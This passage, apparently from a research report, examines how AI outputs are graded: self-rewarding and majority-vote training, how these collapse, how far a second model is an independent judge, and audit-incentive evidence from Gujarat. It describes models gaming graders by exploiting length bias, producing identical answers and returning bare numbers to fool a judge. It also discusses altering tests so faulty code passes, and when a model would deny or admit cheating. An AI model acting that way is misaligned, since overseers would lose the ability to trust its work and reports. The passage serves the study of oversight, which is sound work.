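In those experiments, the grades came from a separate model that stayed the same throughout. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the grader to improve during training, so they had the model being trained do the grading. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then went as follows:

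1. A fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring answer and less likely to write the other.
6. The changed model starts the next round.

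Averaging three scores reduces random error, but it can't remove a mistake the grader makes every time. If the model favored its own writing uniformly, that would do no harm here, because it wrote all four answers. Overrating long answers would do harm, because the answers differ in length.

Over two rounds of self-graded training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its grading also improved, agreeing with people's rankings of pairs of answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences matched GPT-4's.

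Meanwhile, the average answer became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues note that judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so length may explain part of the gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and the score on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains would have continued or reversed, as they did for Gao and colleagues. (*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve results in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution.)

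### Letting the most common answer count as correct

For problems with a short final answer, the model doesn't need to write a judgement at all. *TTRL* (2025) and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use agreement among the model's own answers instead:

1. The model solves the same problem many times (32 times for Shafayat and colleagues, 64 for *TTRL*).
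2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.
5. The changed model votes on the next problems.

A model's most common answer over many tries is right more often than a single answer, and the method depends on this. Training can then teach the model to give that most common answer on its first try.

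Now suppose the correct answer to a problem is 17, but the model answers 12 half the time, 17 a quarter of the time, and something else in the remaining quarter. In a vote of 64 solutions, 12 wins about 99% of the time. Suppose it wins every vote, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of answering 12 by 1.5:

| Rounds of training | Answers 12 (average reward) | Answers 17 (true accuracy) | Overclaim ratio |
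|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 2 | 69% | 15% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 88% | 6% | 15 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.9% | 115 |

The reward almost doubles while the accuracy falls nearly to zero. By the tenth round, more than half of samples of 64 solutions would contain no correct solution. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the extinction of the correct answer and tests a safeguard that raised one model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 57.6% to 59.7%.

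Once all the solutions agree, they all earn the same reward, so training has nothing more to reinforce on that problem. Users also lose a useful warning, because a 50–25 split would have shown that the answer was uncertain, while 64 identical answers make it look nearly certain.

If the model had answered 17 half the time, the same training would have raised accuracy from 50% to 98%. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that if the same answer remains the most common and each training step makes it more likely, its share approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to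 wrong.

### Rapid gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three collections of problems. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems that it hadn't trained on. For two of the collections, majority-vote training did as well as training on the true answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy on unseen problems rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply as the reward jumped. When the researchers read the model's output, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer for nearly every problem. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers agree perfectly, so it earns the full reward.

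He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tried five rewards that the model could produce for itself, including majority vote and several measures of confidence. *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that such measures reward a model for concentrating its probability on a few possible outputs, which does not directly measure whether the output is right.

Each reward had a flaw the model could exploit. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a solution, so shorter solutions scored better and the model's answers got shorter. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the words, and the model lowered the average by repeating itself. Majority vote and a measure called self-certainty deteriorated more slowly. Even the most stable of the many training settings that He and colleagues tried led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

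The results depend heavily on the model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority-vote training helped only models specialised in mathematics. The general model Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps. Training on self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, eventually led to collapse in every setting tested, even though *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) had found it more stable than other such measures. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence-based rewards on programming and also found early benefits, followed by a risk of reinforcing wrong solutions.

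*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives good evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. The researchers trained one model on all the majority answers and another on only the correct ones. The first improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the second stayed stable. Before the first model's performance dropped, its majority answers had become steadily less accurate, so each round of training was making the next round's labels worse.

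### Why many wrong votes can do little harm

The example with 12 and 17 treats one problem in isolation. In practice, a training step combines adjustments from many problems, and they all change the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimates that with batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect unless errors on many problems change the model in the same direction.

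They tested this by changing some of the true grades and comparing the direction of the combined adjustment with its direction under the true grades. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. When they changed 20% of the grades at random, the score stayed at 1 within measurement error. When they changed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, it dropped to 0.29. When the rule changed 31% of the grades, the score was −0.13, so training would have made the model slightly worse.

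Majority-vote errors behaved like the random changes. In five models, the combined adjustment from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, to within measurement error. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems not used in training. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would have corrected. Training on other problems can therefore correct some of a model's wrong majority answers.

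Training on true answers still produced a better model after those 20 steps. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, majority-vote training improved the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But the accuracy of the model's majority answer across 64 attempts rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to reach its old majority answer in one attempt.

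The training runs were short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness, so an early gain does not prove that the votes supplied useful information. Over nine training steps, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. That could help explain how training can go well at first and collapse hundreds of steps later.

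### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This seems surprising, because the model sees each problem much more often in a small set. Small sets may be stable because the model just settles on an answer to each problem, with little effect on how it solves others.

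*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a more detailed mechanism. In its simplest model, a problem has two possible answers, the system votes with three samples, and *p* is the chance of giving the first answer. The average push towards that answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). It is positive when *p* is above one half, negative when *p* is below it, and close to zero once the system is nearly certain.

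The system also has a general inclination towards one answer across all the problems, such as a habit of replying with a particular number. Training on any problem affects this shared inclination, while the preference specific to one problem changes only when that problem comes up. With more problems in the set, each specific preference takes longer to settle, which gives the shared inclination more time to grow and dominate. In this model, a system that is confident about every problem from the start never collapses, though it may stay confidently wrong.

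Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared inclination prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. But his method for predicting which runs would collapse was no more accurate than predicting that all of them would.

*TTRL* trains a model on the same problems it has to answer, without access to the answers. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then stayed stable. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became consistently wrong on those problems but still improved on other mathematics tests. Training on a small set of problems can therefore improve a model without giving correct answers to those problems.

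### When checking is easier than answering

Self-grading is more likely to work when a model can check an answer more reliably than it can find one. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. He et al. had models write solutions and then judge in a separate step whether each was correct.

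This worked much better than rewarding confidence. A Qwen3-1.7B model already trained to follow instructions rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. An untrained version improved with one set of checking instructions but not another. In the experiments with untrained models, real accuracy kept rising even though the accuracy of the self-assigned rewards fell at around step 200, as the models began to exploit the checker, before recovering and staying above 50%.

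Countdown is an unusually favourable case because a calculator could check every answer with certainty. Checking an essay or a business plan may be almost as hard as writing one.

The other favourable condition is that the model is already mostly right, and for good reasons. Rahman and colleagues found that the models that did best usually wrote reasoning that supported their final answers. Llama 3.2 3B did poorly at first, but majority-vote training helped it after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning. Examples that gave only the final solution did not have this effect.

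A short trial run can indicate how strong a model's starting point is. He et al. trained seven models on majority votes, with settings chosen to speed up collapse. Depending on the model, it took between 14 and 195 steps for the share of correct rewards to fall below 1%. The models that lasted longest tended to gain the most from later training on true answers.

### Adding answers checked from outside

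The easiest way to use outside evidence is to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used the true answers only to track accuracy. Stopping when accuracy on those problems peaked gave nearly the best results on the other tests as well. The reward was still rising at that point, so it could not have shown when to stop.

It also helps to keep the grades from changing as the model does. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed during training. Performance became much more stable, and its peak was about as high. However, Wilson and colleagues found that as training went on, fixed labels gave much less of the useful adjustment than fresh votes did, although the fixed labels were nearly as accurate. Another approach is to compare votes on differently worded versions of a question. In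 *Co-rewarding* (2025), this kept voting accuracy stable, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting declined sharply.

None of these methods gives the model the right answer to a problem when its majority answer is wrong, as training on known answers does. A few known answers may be enough. *TraPO* (2025) combined problems that had known answers with others that the model graded itself, and came close to matching the performance of fully supervised training with 10% of the labels. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the known answers to learn how correct and incorrect solutions differ, then used those differences to decide which self-assigned rewards to trust. With 10% of the labels, its models did better than models trained on all of them.

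Rahman and colleagues' experiments with false labels also suggest that training can still improve a model when only a minority of the labels are true. The researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were false, but Llama models got worse results once half were false. Unlike majority votes, these labels did not change during training, and at least 30% of them were always true.

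For reward models, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons on the answers the model has learned to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that spreading the same movement *d* over *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by *β* *d* log *k*. They assumed that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round but did not test this. New comparisons would reduce the loss from unfamiliar answers but not ordinary selection inflation, which belongs to the *α* term.

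Outside checks don't always prevent a model from exploiting its grader. For example, programs can pass tests without doing the job, although capping the reward at the best honest score can make cheating less worthwhile. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), small models were supposed to solve problems by writing code. Without checked answers, some learned to return a bare number, which the judge model scored far above a reasonable but incorrect program. Adding checked answers usually stopped this, but sometimes the models kept exploiting the judge on problems that had none. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program shorter than four lines, but in some runs every answer scored zero and training still collapsed.

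## How far a second AI model is an independent judge

Developers who don't want a model to grade its own work often give the job to another model, because human graders are slow and expensive. The second model may be a fresh copy of the first, another model from the same *family* (a developer's line of related models, such as GPT or Claude), or a model from another developer. GPT-5 ranked its own patches much better in a fresh context. But if a model learned in training that a wrong method is right, a fresh copy will probably approve that method too.

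### What a more distant checker adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and models check the solutions without seeing the correct answers. They measured a checker's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the original 60%.

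The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger for answers from other models in the same family, and largest for answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family, including their own, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Self-checking likely helped least partly because recent reasoning models already check their work as they write, which would leave few errors for the same model to catch in a second check. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

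Verifier gain can exaggerate the benefit of distance, because a strong model's answers leave less room for improvement. If the solver in the example were right 90 times out of 100, the same checker would accept 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the gain would be only 6 points. The share of wrong answers accepted is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many answers were right, although a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

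### Favouritism towards relatives

A judge might give its relatives high scores because their work is good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate quality from favouritism. Nine models answered 596 requests and rated all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer as well. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

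judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *c* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *d* (if a relative wrote it)

Here *a* is the judge's general leniency, *b* is how closely its scores follow the human ones, *c* is its bias towards itself and *d* is its bias towards related models. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25. People rate the judge's own answer 0.7 and an unrelated model's answer 0.5. The judge then gives its own answer 0.81 and the other 0.40. The difference in quality accounts for 0.16 of the gap, and the judge's bias towards itself accounts for the other 0.25.

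The GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even marked its own answers down. The biases were small, but most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 could reverse the ranking of two good models.

The method assumes that, apart from favouritism, judges score answers by the same standards as people. If a judge scores a certain style higher than people do, and other models in its family write in that style, the estimate of family bias will include that preference. The results barely changed when Spiliopoulou and colleagues allowed for answer length or replaced the human scores with scores from a model family they had left out of the comparison.

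*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge favors its own model family, without using human scores, by comparing how judges from different families treat the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families in the experiment showed this bias, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing how a single judge treated different families would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased and Yi, another family, looked neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

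Answers from related models were also easier for a judge to predict, with each fragment of text about twice as probable on average. Allowing for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it. These were older open models, and in 55% of comparisons a judge picked a different winner when the answers appeared in reverse order. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the bias.

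Favouritism also appears in newer models and on tasks with clear answers. Pombal and colleagues had models judge whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to wrongly judge that a failing program would pass if it was written by a related model, GPT-oss-120B, rather than an unrelated one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its related models, the ratio was 1.6.

### Judges that favour their students

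Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model or a related one then judges the student, it may overrate the student for having picked up its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

"Preference Leakage" used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. It had each teacher answer the same 30,000 requests, then trained separate copies of two small models, the students, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. The *preference leakage score* compares two teachers at a time. It measures the percentage by which each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both teachers' win rates for that student, and takes the mean of the two results. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other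 teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. The score is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers:

| Who wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
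| A relative from a different generation | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the bias can pass from a judge to its student and on to the student's student with little loss. However, the bias is not inevitable, as the score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. The score shows only that each teacher favoured its own students, not which teacher judged the students more accurately.

Hiding the students' names would not solve the problem, because the judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers. The answers still carried traces of the teacher, which a small program trained to identify it could do 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove either their style or their formatting nearly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students. Leakage also grew with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear safe level. Since most developers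 don't publish their training data, someone choosing a judge often can't tell how closely it is related to the model it will assess.

### Different models with the same mistakes

A judge model that shows no favouritism can still approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

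Shared mistakes distort scores when a judge treats its own answers as correct. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model gets the same 20 wrong, 12 of them with the same wrong answer as the judge, and also misses another 10. The judge marks 82 of its answers correct, when only 70 are. A stronger model misses just 10 questions, all among the judge's 20, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 6 of them. The judge marks 86 of its answers correct instead of 90, because it marks 10 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Kim and colleagues found that real judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate ones.

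Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They measured similarity with multiple-choice questions as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this remained true after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model had been the better of the two, with 51%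 against 41%.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability. The likely cause is that a judge that believes the same falsehood as the model it is marking will accept it as true. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them, so a more capable judge may be less independent of the model it marks.

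### What a panel is worth

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces random error, but less so when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* judges each have errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent judges would have variance *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

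*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more helps very little, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Judges | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that the judges are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation and that every score has equal weight. It describes averages, so it is only a guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. It also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If every judge adds 5 points to every AI-written answer, the panel's average for those answers is 5 points too high, however many judges it has. The correlation wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every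 score.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

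Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within model families and 0.39 between them. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.46. Some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible answers to questions on which people disagreed, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

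Kohli found that the best single judge matched the panel on this task (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two similar ones, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weaker members can outvote a strong one, but someone without an answer key may not know which judge is best, and using a panel at least avoids picking the worst. Panels can also beat all their members. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports this for a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions that judged product labels for online shops, although the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. In that panel, correlations were clearly higher within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding new instructions.

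A panel can also reduce favouritism. When Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different families, the panel was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failed programs as those of unrelated models. With GPT-5 as the only judge, the ratio was about 20. GPT-5 had one of the five votes, so at least two other judges had to wrongly pass any failed program that the panel passed. Much of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from mistakes that other models also have trouble detecting.

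### Adding a human judge

People can make different mistakes from language models. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate favours people because the same group's majority view defined the correct answers. He also drew each answer at random from the whole group, so the calculation couldn't include habits that one person repeats across many questions.

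Individual people can be unreliable too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, and discarded one person's work because it failed their quality checks. The other two agreed on only 266 pairs.

Even so, one human could add more to a panel than any number of similar models. Suppose a person is as accurate as each of Kohli's nine models but makes unrelated errors. Adding the person's score, weighted nearly half as much as the nine models' average, would raise the panel's value from 2.2 to 3.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could never raise it above 2.6. In a simple average of ten scores, the person's score would count for only a tenth, and the panel would be worth about 2.6.

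### When a weaker judge is the better choice

A judge that favours related models can still be the most accurate one available. In Pombal and colleagues' programming experiment, GPT-5 favoured related models more than any other judge did, but it was also the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Suppose one judge passes 1% of failed programs from unrelated models and 12% of those from related models, while a less able judge passes 20% of failed programs from any model. The first is better for deciding whether a given program works, but the second may be fairer for ranking models from different families, because its mistakes don't favour one family.

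Whether distance makes up for lower ability depends on how many of the actor's mistakes the stronger judge shares. Suppose a strong relative catches 90% of the failures that it doesn't misunderstand in the same way as the actor, but shares the actor's misunderstanding in 40% of all failures. It then catches 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A weaker outsider that catches 70% and shares the misunderstanding in only 10% of failures catches 63%. The outsider is the better choice as long as its own rate is above 60%. If it falls to 50%, the outsider catches only 45% of the actor's failures, and its independence isn't worth the loss. (This leaves out false alarms, which a weak judge may also raise more often.)

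Better evidence can matter more than either a judge's ability or its distance from the actor. If the weakest of these outside models is given the result of a withheld test that exposes 80% of the failures, and it catches its usual 45% of the rest, it catches 89% in all. That is far more than the strong related model catches without the test. With the test result, the related model catches 91%, so the choice between them makes little difference. A second judge that sees only the actor's account has no separate evidence to check it against.

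Giving the judge an answer key has a similar effect. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model compared answers with the correct ones, and 11 human graders agreed with 97.5% of its verdicts. The model didn't have to solve the problems, so gaps in its knowledge mattered much less than they did for the judges that Goel and colleagues tested.

A simple program given human-graded examples can agree with human assessors more closely than a language model does. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Giving them 16 human grades per topic raised their agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and removed most of their tendency to grade too generously. More than half of the gain came from the first four examples, one for each grade. A Claude Sonnet judge also improved when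 given the same examples, but the programs' agreement with the assessors was still higher by 0.12 on one collection and 0.04 on another. This is probably because the programs turned the examples into explicit rules, while Sonnet still graded too high on the second collection.

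## Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

A separate assessor can have good instruments and its own evidence and still report what the actor wants. The actor may choose the assessor, pay it, control what it sees, or be able to replace it. Raytheon, for example, was paid to help judge its own Patriot missile, and the army scientists at Mortain had a stake in crediting guns instead of aircraft. It is hard to tell how much such arrangements changed the verdicts without comparing similar assessments made under different arrangements.

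Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues made that comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed the way about half the factories in an existing audit scheme got their auditors, and left the rest under the old rules.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. A factory that did not submit a report risked losing its water and electricity.

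The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed four people with suitable degrees, and the regulator had to renew the team's certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

Prices suggest that many auditors never took all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

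The threat of losing a certificate was a weak deterrent to lying. Suppose a team earns the same profit from each of 15 factories, a factory drops any auditor who reports a violation, and the regulator takes away the certificate of any team it catches lying. If one factory is over the limit, an honest report costs the team a fifteenth of its profit, so lying pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 15, or about 7%. If all 15 are over the limit, honest reports cost the team all its profit, so lying pays unless the regulator is certain to catch it. In practice, the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and so hardly reviewed them, which made the risk of getting caught small.

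### A different way to appoint, pay and check

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them hired auditors as before. The other 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
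- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks or so. These colleges never audited this class of factory themselves.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

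If an auditor invented readings at ten factories, and each factory had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, the auditor would escape all repeat visits only about 11% of the time.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. They did not warn the auditors, and the regulator never received the results. These readings provided ground truth for both groups.

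### The effect on false readings and on pollution

The next table combines the study's estimates for all the pollutants. A reading "within the limit" is one that the regulator would accept.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to the repeat reading | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Overclaim ratio | 1.52 | 1.09 |
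| Violations that auditors reported as within the limit | at least 65% | at least 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figure in the last row is a minimum because some auditors may also have falsely reported non-compliance, which would hide some of the false reports of compliance.

The readings under the old rules don't look like honest errors. Inaccurate instruments would scatter results on both sides of the true value. For soot and other particles in chimney gas, auditors reported 73% of the factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. More factories were also very clean than the auditors had reported. An auditor who makes up a number has no reason to make it unusually low, and a figure just inside the limit attracts little attention.

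Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it had been assigned to the factory than when the factory had hired it. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

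Factories under the new rules also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. A likely reason, based on the regulator's own files, is that an honest report risked severe penalties mainly for the worst polluters. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time for readings just above the limit.

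The size of this reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

### Why the parts of the package are hard to separate

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also reinforce one another. A higher fee does not help much if the auditor can keep the money and invent the readings. Repeat visits deter auditors less if factories keep rewarding lenient ones with more work. Random assignment does not produce measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them.

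There is some evidence about individual parts of the new rules, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution under these rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began. It had been falling until then, as the factories cleaned up, and the group under the old rules showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus mattered, but anything else that changed for the new group at the same time could also have contributed.

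Repeat visits may have helped even where factories still chose and paid the auditor. Late in the study, audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated gave more accurate reports at these factories, probably because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

The Gujarat trial cannot show what would happen if an actor chose its own auditor but paid a generous fee. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that comes closer to this case. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

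The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Two years may be too short to judge the reform, though, because auditors and the staff who repeat their readings could eventually start to collude. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

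### Rewarding an honest account of one's own work

The second-year bonus rewarded auditors for accuracy whether or not the factory passed. A developer can try something similar with an AI model by training it on two separate rewards, one for doing the task and one for honestly reporting how it did it. Suppose a model changes a test so that its faulty program passes. If a single reward depends on the work appearing to succeed, the model may lose it by admitting the change, but with separate rewards it can admit the change, keep the task reward and also earn the one for honesty.

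Someone still has to decide whether the account is honest. Suppose a judge model checks for cheating and gives the second reward if the account matches its finding. If the judge detects 60% of the cheating, a model that has cheated earns this reward 60% of the time by admitting it and 40% of the time by denying it, so training favours admission. If the judge detects only 40%, the figures are reversed and training favours denial.

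The judge models in *ImpossibleBench* had detection rates both above and below that threshold when they checked larger software projects. An admission can show the judge where to look, so honesty would be the better strategy in more cases than this calculation implies. Rewarding every admission would avoid the need for detection, but the model could then earn the reward by confessing to things it hadn't done.

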